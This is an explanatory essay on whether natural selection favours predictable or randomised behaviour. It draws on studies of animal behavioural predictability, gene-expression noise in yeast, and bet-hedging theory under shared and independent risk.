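# Does natural selection favour predictable behaviour over randomness?

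## What counts as random behaviour, and how selection acts on it

Whether natural selection favours predictable or random behaviour can depend on what predators have learnt to expect. In an invented example, two prey animals of the same species live in the same field. When a predator charges, one always flees left, while the other flees left or right at random, with equal probability. If the better cover is on the left, the random animal runs the wrong way in half of its escapes, and its kind should die out over the generations. But if the local predators have learnt to cut off animals that flee left, the random animal may well do better.

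In *Why Be Random?* (2021), Icard describes a familiar view in Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, on which a person may leave a decision to a coin only when the options look equally attractive. Yet Icard also observes that the behaviour of people and other animals often seems random.

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary in a trait, offspring resemble their parents in that trait, and the variants differ in fitness. An individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. Biologists also measure the fitness of a lineage, which is its long-run growth rate, and the two measures can give different results. For the animals in the field, we can use individual fitness and suppose that left-runners leave 1.1 surviving offspring each on average, coin-tossers leave 1.0, and all offspring copy their parent's habit. Starting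 from equal numbers, the left-runners outnumber the coin-tossers by about 117 to one after fifty generations. If offspring did not copy the habit, the left-runners' extra young would be no more likely than others to run left, so the advantage would not accumulate.

Here, offspring copy a rule for behaving, which game theorists call a strategy. A deterministic strategy gives the same action whenever the animal's situation, information and memory are the same. A randomising strategy, also called a mixed strategy, fixes only the probabilities of the actions. A deterministic strategy can still produce varied behaviour. "Run the opposite way from last time" and "run downwind" are both deterministic, because the animal's memory or the wind determines the direction of each escape. Someone who only counted escapes under either rule could easily find as many to the left as to the right.

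### Four things that pass for randomness

If animals in the field run left and right equally often, half of them may always run left and the other half always right, or every animal may run both ways. In the first case, the variation lies between individuals, and anyone who knows an individual can predict its next escape. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, note that some theoretical frameworks treat these two arrangements as equivalent. They analysed a series of models, from simple fluctuating selection to a hawk–dove game (a model of contests between fighters and those that give way) in a finite population, and found that selection does act differently on the two arrangements, though in subtle ways. One possible reason is that a predator that meets the same animal twice can exploit its habit of running left, but gains nothing from having watched an animal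 that chooses its direction at random.

Suppose now that one animal does run both ways, but always downwind. Biologists call this plasticity, a change of behaviour in response to a cue. To an observer who does not know the wind direction, the animal's choices will look random. This confusion is a realistic worry because escaping animals often respond to cues. Surka and colleagues (2025), who study wild marmots, cite numerous studies across many kinds of animal in which the distance at which an animal takes flight depends on what it stands to lose or gain by fleeing. Its timing will look erratic to an observer who does not know what it stands to lose on a given day.

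One individual's behaviour may also vary in ways that no outside cue explains. An animal might flee left one day and right the next, although the wind, the ground and the angle of attack are the same. Even this need not involve a randomising strategy. The animal might push off from whichever hind foot carries its weight when it notices the predator. That strategy is deterministic by the definition above, because the state of the animal's body is part of its situation, and somebody with access to its muscles and nerves could predict every turn. A predator twenty metres away lacks that information, so the turns are still unpredictable to the animal they need to evade.

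Physical chance, the last of the four, refers to events that the preceding physical state does not fully determine. Whether or not such events ever steer an animal, a predator that cannot see the foot does no better than it would if the animal's direction were a matter of physical chance. Selection responds only to where the animal ran and whether it lived.

### Measuring predictability

Biologists cannot inspect an animal's strategy, so they infer its predictability from repeated observations. Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, describe the method for researchers who track animals in the wild. The researcher measures the same individual many times and estimates its average behaviour. Next comes an estimate of how that individual's behaviour shifts with known influences, such as temperature or the time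 of year. Subtracting both leaves a remainder for each observation. In symbols, the behaviour *y* of individual *i* on occasion *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *m* is the population average, *a*ᵢ the individual's own departure from it, *x*ᵢⱼ the measured influence, *b*ᵢ the strength of the individual's response to it, and *e*ᵢⱼ the remainder. Behavioural predictability is how little *e*ᵢⱼ varies. A narrow spread means a predictable animal.

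Older statistical models assume that this spread is the same for every individual, so they cannot detect differences in predictability. Newer ones, called double hierarchical models, estimate each individual's average and spread together. When Hertel and colleagues applied this approach to 35 African elephants, the animals differed in their average movements, in how they adjusted those movements over time, and in how predictable they were. Across species and behaviours, differences between individuals' averages account for only about 40% of the total variance. The rest is variation within individuals, which includes ordinary plasticity and, as Horváth, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2023) point out in *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations*, measurement error.

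The main weakness of the method is that an unmeasured cue looks like randomness. If a left turn is scored as 0 and a right turn as 1, the habitual left-runner's escapes have a variance of 0 and the coin-tosser's have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. The animal that runs downwind also scores 0.25 in a field where the wind blows equally often from either side. Once somebody records the wind, the animal's unexplained variance drops to 0, although its behaviour has not changed. An estimate of predictability therefore depends on which influences the researcher measured. On its own, it gives little more than an upper limit on how much chance there is in the behaviour.

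*Understanding the unexplained* (Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro, 2021) reanalysed 39 datasets on behaviour and physiology on a common scale, each with at least 20 individuals measured five times or more. Individuals differed in predictability in almost all of them. The average coefficient of variation was 0.26, meaning that the standard deviation of individuals' spreads was about a quarter of the average spread. Individuals differed less in field studies than in laboratory studies. If most of the measured unpredictability consisted of missed cues, one would expect the opposite, because conditions vary freely in the field.

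That counts against the simplest version of the missed-cue explanation but doesn't rule it out. Mitchell and colleagues note that an unmeasured influence that disturbs every animal's behaviour equally would widen all the spreads, making the differences between them look relatively smaller. The field studies also tended to use different tests from the laboratory ones, and the search for datasets was informal. Finally, a controlled room doesn't remove internal cues, such as an animal's hormones and reproductive state.

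### Whether predictability is inherited

Selection can shape predictability only if offspring resemble their parents in it. Some of the best evidence from the wild comes from yellow-bellied marmots, large burrowing rodents, at a field station in Colorado. Martin, Pirotta and colleagues, in *Genetic basis of between-individual and within-individual variance of docility* (2017), used records of 11,389 captures of 1,576 marmots between 2002 and 2014. At each capture, the researchers noted whether the animal bit the trap, called in alarm, struggled, chattered its teeth or hesitated before moving into the handling bag, and combined these observations into a docility score from 1 (pugnacious) to 6 (docile). They used DNA samples to build a family tree. After accounting for age, season, time of day and how often the animal had been through the procedure before, they tested whether relatives were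 alike in how much each animal's scores still varied.

Martin and colleagues estimated the heritability of predictability in marmots, the share of its variation that traces to genetic differences, at 0.027 (95% credible interval 0.016 to 0.048), compared with 0.106 for average docility in the same model. The low figure is weak evidence that selection has little to work on, because it compares genetic differences in spread with the variation among single squared deviations from the expected score, and one observation is very poor evidence about a spread. The genetic standard deviation in residual variance is more informative. It was 35.5% of the average residual variance, so an animal one genetic standard deviation above the average has a residual variance about a third larger than the norm. Martin and colleagues read this as a high potential for change under selection.

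The missed-cue problem applies to this result too. If some marmots react more strongly than others to a condition nobody recorded, and that sensitivity runs in families, it will appear in the model as heritable unpredictability. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured interactions produce the same statistical pattern.

A laboratory study by Prentice, Houslay and colleagues, *Genetic variance for behavioural 'predictability' of stress response* (2020), left less room for such cues. It tested 330 guppies of known ancestry in 2,970 trials, about nine per fish. One technician placed each fish alone in a shallow tank, and a camera tracked it for three minutes. A calm fish explores the tank efficiently, while a stressed one races along the walls. The fish differed in how consistent they were from trial to trial, and part of that difference was again genetic. Even so, Prentice and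 colleagues interpret the result as a sign that some genotypes respond more than others to unknown environmental variables. If so, the guppies inherit a sensitivity to their environment, and their behaviour may not be random. Selection can still act on a heritable tendency to vary, whatever produces the variation, but the cause matters in deciding whether to call the guppies' strategy a randomising one.

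*Intra-Individual Behavioural Variability* (Henriksen, Höglund and colleagues, 2020) describes such variability in chickens as a trait under genetic control. But *Behavioural predictability in chickens in response to anxiogenic stimuli* (2025) reports that a hen's level of the stress hormone corticosterone while she forms her eggs influences how predictable her offspring are. The marmot model had no separate term for maternal effects, so some of the family resemblance attributed to genes may have come from effects like this one.

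Selection may also change predictability without acting on it directly. In the guppies, the genotypes that explored most were the most consistent, with a genetic correlation of −0.92 between average exploration and spread, so selection for exploration would also increase predictability. The marmots showed no such genetic link. Across 44 species, Horváth and colleagues found that the correlation between average behaviour and predictability was near zero on average, though within particular systems it was often strong and could be positive or negative.

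Martin and colleagues describe another indirect route, which needs no correlation. If only individuals above some high threshold survive, more variable individuals have an advantage because they cross it more often. Variability then spreads even though being unpredictable is not useful in itself. With a bell-shaped distribution and a threshold two units above the mean, an individual with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds the threshold about 2% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 1.5 does so about 9% of the time.

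Direct evidence that predictability affects survival in the wild is recent and limited. In *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability*, Gulotta, Wightman and colleagues (2025) followed 108 male wild turkeys in Georgia and South Carolina with satellite transmitters. Hunters tended to kill males that were more active and less predictable in their activity, while natural predators tended to kill less active, more predictable ones. Faster birds were also less predictable, with a correlation of 0.71, so it is hard to tell whether speed or unpredictability affected survival. Still, the same combination of traits carried opposite risks from hunters and natural predators, which is a reason not to expect selection to favour either predictability or unpredictability in every case.

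Whether selection favours random behaviour depends heavily on the kind of risk an animal faces. A drought strikes every carrier of a strategy in the same year, so the risk is shared. A hawk takes its victims one at a time, so the risk is independent and averages out over many carriers. The outcome also depends on whether a predator, rival or partner is trying to anticipate what the animal will do, and whether the animal already knows which option is better or could still find out by trying the other. The case against random behaviour is strongest when risks are independent, no other animal is trying to predict what the animal will do, and it has nothing left to learn about its options.

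## Why random choice usually lowers fitness

Take an animal for which all these conditions hold, and give it a choice of two nest sites. Nesting in the bank yields 3 surviving offspring on average, and nesting in the reeds yields 2. If the animal picks the bank with probability *p* and the reeds otherwise, its expected number of offspring is

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

This number rises in a straight line as *p* increases and is highest at *p* = 1, so the animal does best to nest in the bank every time. With any number of options, always choosing the best one does at least as well as randomising, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. If both sites yielded 3 offspring, every value of *p* would give 3, and an animal that tossed a coin would do as well as one that always used the bank. The Bayesian view Icard describes permits a coin toss only when the options tie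 like this.

Even occasional mistakes can greatly reduce an animal's descendants over time. An animal that nests in the reeds one time in ten has 2.9 offspring on average, about 3.3% fewer than one that never does. If offspring copy their parent's rule, the ratio of error-prone to error-free animals falls by that fraction every generation, reaching about 3% of its starting value after 100 generations. An error rate of 1% reduces the average number of offspring by only a tenth as much. The ratio would still be at 72% of its starting value after 100 generations, so rare errors can last a long time.

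Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, give the argument a more general form. Each individual in their model makes one choice in its life between two actions. It takes one of them with probability *f* and the other with probability 1 − *f*, and passes *f* on unchanged to its offspring. The number of offspring that follows from each action is itself a matter of luck. If every individual has its own separate luck, a large group with the same *f* multiplies each generation by a factor very close to

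*f m*₁ + (1 − *f*) *m*₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average numbers of offspring from the two actions. The group's growth rate is the logarithm of this factor, which is highest when *f* is 0 or 1, depending on which average is larger.

The riskiness of each action makes no difference here. Suppose nests in the bank produce 6 offspring half the time and none the other half. A thousand animals nesting there would still produce about 3,000 young, give or take about 3%. The choice that maximises an individual's expected offspring therefore also maximises its lineage's long-run growth rate. When animals share the risk, as when one flood destroys every nest in the bank, the choice that maximises one may not maximise the other.

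Brennan and Lo call the behaviour in this model "mindless" because the choice is statistically independent of the environment, including the payoffs. When they drop that assumption, the growth rate gains an extra term for the correlation between individuals' choices and the payoffs. An animal that moved to the reeds whenever they were the better site would outdo both fixed rules. Its behaviour would vary, but the gain would come from matching its choice to the circumstances, which is plasticity. The extra term is zero for a coin toss, because the result is unrelated to the payoffs.

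### When behaviour varies by degrees

Much behaviour is a matter of degree. A marmot can run when a fox is 20 metres away, or 19, or 26. Running late is dangerous and running early wastes feeding time, so fitness has a peak somewhere in between. Near the top of any smooth peak, fitness falls roughly with the square of the distance from the best value. In symbols, an animal that behaves at *z* when the best value is *z*\* has fitness

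*w*(*z*) ≈ *w*(*z*\*) − ½*k*(*z* − *z*\*)²

where *k* is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the peak bends. If the animal's behaviour averages *z*\* with a standard deviation of *s*, the squared term averages *s*², and the animal loses about ½*ks*² through variability alone. Hausser, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *Central dogma rates and the trade-off between precision and economy*, derive the same expression for the amount of a protein in a cell and call the loss the noise load.

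Suppose the marmot's best distance is 20 metres, where it would leave 3 offspring, and *k* is 0.01. A standard deviation of 5 metres lowers its average number of offspring by 0.125, or about 4%. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 metres cuts the loss to about 1%. Most of the benefit comes from removing the largest deviations, and further precision adds less and less, whereas in the nest-site example each percentage point of error reduced fitness by the same amount.

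If an animal's average behaviour is away from the optimum, some random deviations bring it closer, but deviations still lower fitness on average. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum. An animal two units away loses 4 units of fitness. Deviating one unit towards the optimum reduces that loss to 1, a gain of 3, while deviating one unit away from it raises the loss to 9, a further loss of 5. The average of the two is a loss of 1. In this model, the average loss from deviating depends only on the variance, not on how far the animal's average is from the optimum or on the shape of the distribution around it.

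This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Where a curve bends downwards, the average of its heights at several points is lower than its height at the average of those points. Where it bends upwards, the inequality is reversed and variation raises average fitness. Weinreich and colleagues note that a large change in the environment could leave a population far from the new optimum, on a part of the curve that bends upwards, where selection would favour more noise until the population had moved closer.

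If fitness changes in a straight line with behaviour, only the average behaviour matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this may apply to some foraging behaviour, whereas the outcome of a predator's attack follows an S-shaped curve, because the prey either escapes or doesn't. A bold animal that lets predators come close may die from a small lapse, while a cautious one that keeps its distance can vary a good deal and still be safe. On this reasoning, selection should make bold animals more consistent. Selection favours more variable behaviour in animals whose average falls below the survival threshold that Martin and colleagues discuss.

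*State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability* (Okuyama, 2020) describes a less obvious source of upward bends. In the model, an animal forages for a fixed number of steps and breeds if it survives them all. Foraging changes its state, such as its fat reserves, which affects both its risk of dying at each step and the number of offspring it has. Multiplying the survival chances for each step produces a curve even if the risk of death and the number of offspring both change linearly with the animal's state.

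In one of Okuyama's cases, each unit of fat adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of death at each step. If 50 steps remain, the animal's fat stays constant, and survivors leave one offspring per unit of fat, an animal with 40 units leaves 0.62 offspring on average. Animals with 30 and 50 units average 1.36 and 0.26, so an even chance of having either amount gives 0.81, which is better than a certain 40 units. Near the amount of fat that maximises expected offspring, certainty is better. An animal with 10 units averages 3.64 offspring, while an even chance of 5 or 15 units gives 3.15.

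Okuyama's full model, in which fat rises and falls as the animal forages, gives a similar pattern. Selection favours high unpredictability when fat is low or high, and complete predictability in between. This result depends on the assumption that erratic behaviour makes an animal's food intake more variable. In a separate simulation of foragers moving between patches of food, irregular visit lengths made intake more variable over 300 time units, but the effect disappeared over 100,000 because good and bad luck evened out.

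The argument about nest sites still holds. The animal with 40 units of fat gains from an even chance of 30 or 50, but it would gain more by going straight to 30, because an average of two outcomes cannot be better than the better one. Variation helps only if the animal can't reliably reach the outcome it needs. The benefit also comes from variation in outcomes, so always visiting the riskier feeding ground could help as much as behaving erratically.

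### Measurements in yeast

A direct test of the curvature argument would compare the number of descendants left by two populations with the same average value of a trait but different spreads. This is hard to arrange with animal behaviour. The best measurements are of the amount of a given protein in individual yeast cells. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, then translates each copy into protein. Both steps depend on chance encounters between molecules, so genetically identical cells in the same flask end up with different amounts of the protein. Biologists call this variation gene expression noise.

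Cells can make the same amount of protein with more or less random variation, or noise. To produce 1,000 molecules an hour, a cell might make 100 RNA copies and translate each 10 times, or make one copy and translate it 1,000 times. The second method is noisier because gaining or losing a single copy changes protein output much more. Fraser, Hirsh and colleagues (2004), in *Noise Minimization in Eukaryotic Gene Expression*, reasoned that if noise is harmful, yeast should use the steadier method for essential genes, those it cannot live without. They sorted yeast genes into 15 groups with similar rates of protein production. In 14 of the groups, essential genes were more common among the third of genes with the fewest translations per copy than among the third with the most. Genes for proteins that must fit together in larger complexes showed the same bias in all 15 groups.

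Fraser and colleagues inferred noise from production rates rather than measuring it, and they acknowledged that essential genes might use this production method for an unrelated reason. According to a review by Richard and Yvert (2014), *How does evolution tune biological noise?*, later measurements of about 4,000 yeast proteins confirmed that essential genes are less noisy. This suggests that selection has reduced noise where it does most harm, but it doesn't show how large that harm is.

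Schmiedel, Carey and Lehner (2019), in *Empirical mean-noise fitness landscapes reveal the fitness impact of gene expression noise*, estimated how much noise in gene expression lowers fitness for 33 yeast genes. They used existing data on strains in which other researchers had replaced a gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how often the cell copies the gene, with one of many artificial promoters. These promoters differed in both the average amount of protein they produced and the noise around that average. By comparing the growth of 74 to 79 strains for each gene, they could separate the two effects. Doubling the noise while keeping the average at its natural level reduced fitness by 0 to 3%, with a mean of 0.9%. The effect was statistically significant for 16 of the 33 genes. A twofold change in the average amount reduced fitness by 1.4%.

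These figures may be too high for yeast genes in general. Most of the 33 genes are essential, and essential genes probably have sharper fitness peaks than others. Schmiedel and colleagues also lacked measurements of the natural promoters' noise. If those promoters are less noisy than the artificial ones, doubling their noise would reduce fitness less than estimated. The cells also grew in a steady supply of glucose, and noise might be less harmful in a changeable environment.

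Duveau, Hodgins-Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, studied a single gene, *TDH3*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down sugar. They built pairs of strains with similar average expression but different noise and grew each pair together for about 40 generations. In the two pairs with average expression close to the natural level (93% and 102% of it), the noisier strain had about 0.1% lower fitness. In the three pairs at 12%, 19% and 59%, the noisier strain grew faster. These averages were far from the optimum, and enough of the noisier strain's cells landed near a good level to outweigh those that landed further away.

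The loss of fitness near the optimum is much smaller than the average loss that Schmiedel and colleagues found, as the curvature formula predicts for a gene with a flat fitness peak. Cells could make up to 75% more of the *TDH3* enzyme than normal with no detectable effect on growth, and even deleting the gene reduced fitness by only about 6%.

Duveau and colleagues also simulated growing populations in which each cell's protein level determined how long it took to divide. When an intermediate protein level was best, the simulation reproduced the experimental pattern. When division time instead fell linearly as protein rose, noise increased growth, because the fastest-dividing cells leave a disproportionate share of the descendants. The effect of variation therefore depends on the shape of the curve relating the trait to the number of descendants. Variation can still be harmful when the trait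 has a linear effect on an intermediate quantity, such as speed or division time.

Small fitness losses from single genes could add up over a whole cell. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* reports a model of metabolism which predicts that expression noise reduces the average fitness of a cell by at least 25%. Experiments on individual genes cannot confirm this prediction.

The yeast results are good evidence that variability by itself can change fitness, and that the direction of the change depends on where the average lies. They don't show how large the effect is for behaviour, because we can't infer the curvature of an animal's fitness peak from a yeast protein. The cells also had no predators that might learn to anticipate them.

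Field studies do not consistently find that variable behaviour lowers an animal's fitness. Gulotta and colleagues found that male turkeys survived less well if they kept more predictable distances from open ground, habitat edges and the places where hunters enter. In the tracking study *Movement predictability of individual barn owls facilitates estimation of home range size*, predictable owls also survived less well, though the unpredictable owls may have been exploring or responding to unmeasured conditions.

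### Why noise persists although it is costly

Even if noise slows growth, yeast still has a lot of it, partly because reducing it also slows growth. Making more RNA copies reduces noise, but each copy uses materials and energy. Hausser and colleagues estimate that copying a typical yeast gene 30 times an hour lowers the cell's growth rate by about 0.00004 per hour. They also estimated production rates for thousands of genes in yeast, gut bacteria, mouse cells and human cells. Almost none combined a high rate of copying with a low rate of translation, the arrangement that is most precise but uses the most materials and energy.

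Cells are physically capable of that combination, since a quarter of the artificial genes that another team put into the bacteria fell in the region that natural genes avoid. Hausser and colleagues explain the gap as a compromise between the noise load and the burden of copying. Their model predicted where the gap begins in all four organisms, although that position varies almost a hundredfold between them. Genes with sharp fitness peaks should be near the edge of the permitted region where the burden of copying is greatest, and genes with flat peaks should be further from it. Existing measurements of the peaks were too uncertain to test this conclusively.

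Cells can also reduce noise by feedback, making less of a protein when there is too much of it and more when there is too little. But a cell has to sense the level of a molecule through other molecules, which it also produces at random moments. An estimate based on few of these signals is unreliable, and waiting for more makes it out of date. In *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) proved that the smallest achievable standard deviation in the molecule's level falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events. Halving it takes at least 16 times as many events, and a tenfold reduction takes at least 10,000 times as many.

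Cells do make very large numbers of signals where they need the precision. Lestas and colleagues point to regulatory genes that cells copy tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. For most purposes, however, more precision eventually stops being worthwhile. Under the curvature formula, each halving of the standard deviation recovers only a quarter as much fitness as the halving before it, while the minimum number of signals multiplies by 16. The best achievable amount of noise is therefore greater than zero, even though every deviation from the optimum is harmful.

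The exact limit depends on the mechanism. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Coupled Reaction Networks for Noise Suppression*, point out that the proof assumes separate reactions for the controlled molecule and the molecules that control it. Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues (2023), in *The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian*, found that the expression of several cell-division genes in fission yeast varies less than the usual assumed minimum for steadily active genes. But precision may have drawbacks besides using energy. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, show that feedback networks cannot keep reducing internal noise without becoming slower or less sensitive to outside signals. Their result concerns biochemical networks, but an animal whose behaviour was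 perfectly steady might also respond less well to its surroundings.

Noise also persists because selection cannot remove very small disadvantages. In any finite population, the frequencies of variants change by chance, which is called genetic drift. The usual rule for organisms with one set of genes, given in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, is that selection can eliminate a harmful variant only if its disadvantage exceeds about 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same drift.

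If that rule applied to the invented marmots and *N*ₑ were 10,000, selection could not remove disadvantages smaller than 0.01%. It could therefore reduce the standard deviation of their flight distance only to about 25 centimetres. With an effective population of a million, the limit would be about 2.5 centimetres. Weinreich and colleagues predict that, among populations at their optimum, larger ones should be less noisy. They note that mutation rates, which they treat as a kind of noise between generations, follow this pattern across cellular life.

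Selection can act on much smaller differences in growth than experiments can detect, because drift overwhelms only the very smallest. Hausser and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference selection can act on is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ per hour, depending on the species. The best experiments detect differences of about 1%, or 0.1% for Duveau and colleagues. Some of the 17 genes that seemed to tolerate extra noise in Schmiedel and colleagues' study may therefore also be under selection for precision.

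The persistence of noise is weak evidence that it is useful, since a harmful trait can also persist if removing it would lower fitness more than keeping it, or if the harm is too slight for selection to act on. Noise may still be useful, however. Viney and Reece (2013), in *Adaptive noise*, argue that it can be adaptive and describe an experiment in which a noisier strain of yeast did better than a less noisy one at high concentrations of an antibiotic. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring fitness in the conditions where the organism lives.

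### What the argument assumes

The formula 2 + *p* holds only if the payoffs stay at 3 and 2. The bank must therefore remain the better site every year, no matter how many neighbours nest there. Brennan and Lo rule out crowding by assuming that one individual's choice does not affect another's offspring.

The argument also assumes that the risks are independent, that no predator or rival is trying to predict the animal, and that the animal has nothing left to learn. If it didn't know which site was better, it might raise one fewer offspring by spending a season in the reeds, but the experience might help it choose well for the rest of its life.

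## Bet-hedging: when a lineage gains from random variation

A flood that destroys every nest in the bank will wipe out a lineage that nests only there, even though the bank yields more offspring on average. When nests at a site share a risk like this, selection can favour a rule that sends some animals to the site that yields fewer on average.

Lineages grow by multiplication, so a population can typically shrink even when its average growth factor is above 1. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) describes a population that either doubles or shrinks to a third of its size in each generation, with equal probability. Its average growth factor is 7/6. Over a long period, about half of the generations are doublings and half are collapses. One of each multiplies the population by 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so it typically shrinks by about 18% per generation. The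 average is above 1 only because of a few extremely lucky histories in which doublings far outnumber collapses.

Typical growth follows the geometric mean fitness, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation over many generations. If a lineage multiplies by *W*₁ with probability *q*₁ and by *W*₂ with probability *q*₂, its geometric mean fitness *G* satisfies

ln *G* = *q*₁ ln *W*₁ + *q*₂ ln *W*₂

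Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into addition, so good and bad luck average out over many generations. According to *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022), the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually predominates in a large population with separate generations and no crowding.

Variation between generations always lowers the geometric mean. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) approximates the geometric mean as the ordinary average minus a correction, which is the variance divided by twice that average. A lineage that multiplies by 3 and by 1 equally often has an average of 2 and a variance of 1, so the approximation gives 1.75, and the true figure is 1.73. A lineage that multiplied by 1.9 every generation would have a lower average but would outgrow it. Bet-hedging is this kind of trade-off,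 with lower average fitness within a generation but less variation in fitness between generations.

### The same choice under shared and independent risk

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) gives an example using the one-choice model from the previous section. In 60% of generations, action *a* yields 3 offspring and action *b* yields none. In the other 40%, *b* yields 3 and *a* yields none. No individual can tell which kind of generation it is in before it chooses.

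An individual that chooses *a* averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 offspring, and one that chooses *b* averages 1.2. Yet a lineage whose members always choose *a* dies out in the first generation that favours *b*. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Its expected number of descendants after ten generations is still 357 per founder, because each founder has 59,049 if the lineage survives.

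Now suppose that the members choose *a* with probability *p*. In a large lineage, a fraction *p* of them choose *a*, so the lineage multiplies by 3*p* when conditions favour *a* and by 3(1 − *p*) when they favour *b*. The logarithm of its geometric mean fitness is therefore

ln *G* = 0.6 ln(3*p*) + 0.4 ln(3(1 − *p*))

The slope of this curve is 0.6/*p* − 0.4/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below 0.6, zero at 0.6 and negative above it. The lineage therefore grows fastest when its members choose *a* 60% of the time. It then multiplies by 1.8 in some generations and 1.2 in others, which gives a geometric mean of about 1.53.

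With a fair coin, half of the members choose correctly in every generation, so the lineage always multiplies by exactly 1.5. The 60/40 lineage grows less steadily, but its higher average more than makes up for the variation. This small advantage compounds, and after 100 generations the 60/40 lineage would typically be about 7.5 times as large.

Under independent risk, one animal's surroundings may favour *a* while its neighbour's favour *b*. In every generation, about 60% of those that choose *a* succeed, and so do about 40% of those that choose *b*. The lineage multiplies by

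3[0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)] = 1.2 + 0.6*p*

This rises in a straight line, as in the nest-site example, and is highest when every member always chooses *a*.

| Probability of choosing *a* | Growth per generation, shared risk | Growth per generation, independent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | extinction | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| 1 | extinction | 1.80 |

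An animal that chooses *a* has a 60% chance of leaving 3 offspring under either kind of risk. The only difference is whether its relatives succeed and fail along with it. If 50 animals all choose *a* and their risks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in 10¹⁹. If they share the risk, the chance is 40%, however many animals there are.

Brennan and Lo calculate that a lineage facing independent risk grows 17.6% faster per generation than one facing shared risk, if each uses its best strategy. After 50 generations, the first lineage would be about 3,325 times as large as the second.

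The best probability of choosing *a* equals the frequency of generations that favour *a* only because a wrong choice leaves no offspring. If a wrong choice still left one, the best probability would be 0.7 under Brennan and Lo's general condition. If it left two or more, the lineage would do best by always choosing *a*, even though every member shared the risk. Shared risk therefore favours randomising only when each action does much better than the other in some generations. The special case in which the probabilities match interests psychologists because people often match probabilities in choice experiments.

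### Between shared and independent risk

Most real risks are partly shared. A dry year is worse for plants on a slope than for those beside a stream, and a hard winter kills some animals in a valley but not others. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, derived a measure of long-term fitness that covers the whole range, for populations of fixed size in which each individual leaves about one surviving offspring on average:

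*r* = *m* − *ρv*/2 − (1 − *ρ*)*v*/*N*

Here *m* is the average number of offspring, *v* is the variance in that number, *N* is the population size, and *ρ* is the correlation between the offspring numbers of two individuals with the same strategy. When *ρ* is 1, variance lowers fitness by *v*/2 in a population of any size. When *ρ* is 0, it lowers fitness by only *v*/*N*, which is negligible in a large population.

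Schreiber applies the formula to organisms that each spend their lives in either wet or dry conditions, with equal probability. Wet specialists have a fitness of 1 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones. Dry specialists have a fitness of 1 in dry conditions and 0.55 in wet ones. A third, diversified genotype produces 75% wet specialists and 25% dry specialists, whichever type the parent was. The wet-specialist genotype has the highest average fitness, at 0.8, compared with about 0.794 for the diversified genotype.

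If all individuals experience the same conditions in a given year, the wet specialists' fitness varies between 1 and 0.6, while the diversified genotype's average varies only between 0.89 and 0.7. Selection then favours the diversified genotype. In a population of 500, selection favours the diversified genotype when the correlation between the conditions that two individuals experience is above about 0.4, and the wet specialists when it is below that. Diversifying has only a small advantage in this example, so moderate differences between individuals' surroundings are enough to remove it.

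### Playing safe and varying

Biologists distinguish two main kinds of bet-hedging. In diversified bet-hedging, individuals with the same genotype differ from one another, so a bad year does not harm them all equally. The 60/40 lineage does this, and so do desert plants whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a strategy that does moderately well in most conditions. Such a strategy can be entirely deterministic, so a lineage can hedge its bets by behaving more predictably.

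Suppose a risky action leaves either 2 or 4 offspring with equal probability, and everyone who takes it in a given generation gets the same result. A safe action always leaves 2.9. The risky action has the higher average, 3, but its geometric mean, which determines long-run growth, is only 2.83. A lineage that always takes the safe action will therefore eventually outgrow one that always takes the risky action.

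A combination does better still in this case. Brennan and Lo show that mixing is best when the safe return lies between the harmonic mean of the risky returns (here 2.67) and their average. With a safe return of 2.9, the lineage grows fastest if each member takes the risk about 29% of the time, although this raises the geometric mean only from 2.9 to 2.91. Everyone should take the risk if the safe return is 2.6, and play safe if it is 3 or more.

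Cautious behaviour is not always bet-hedging. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, give the example of a small bird in winter. Extra fat slows its escape from predators, but too little can mean starvation on a cold night. If some extra fat raises the bird's own expected fitness, carrying it is insurance, which would benefit the bird even if each bird's risk were independent of the others'. Carrying still more fat would be conservative bet-hedging only if it lowered the bird's own expected fitness but made the lineage's growth steadier.

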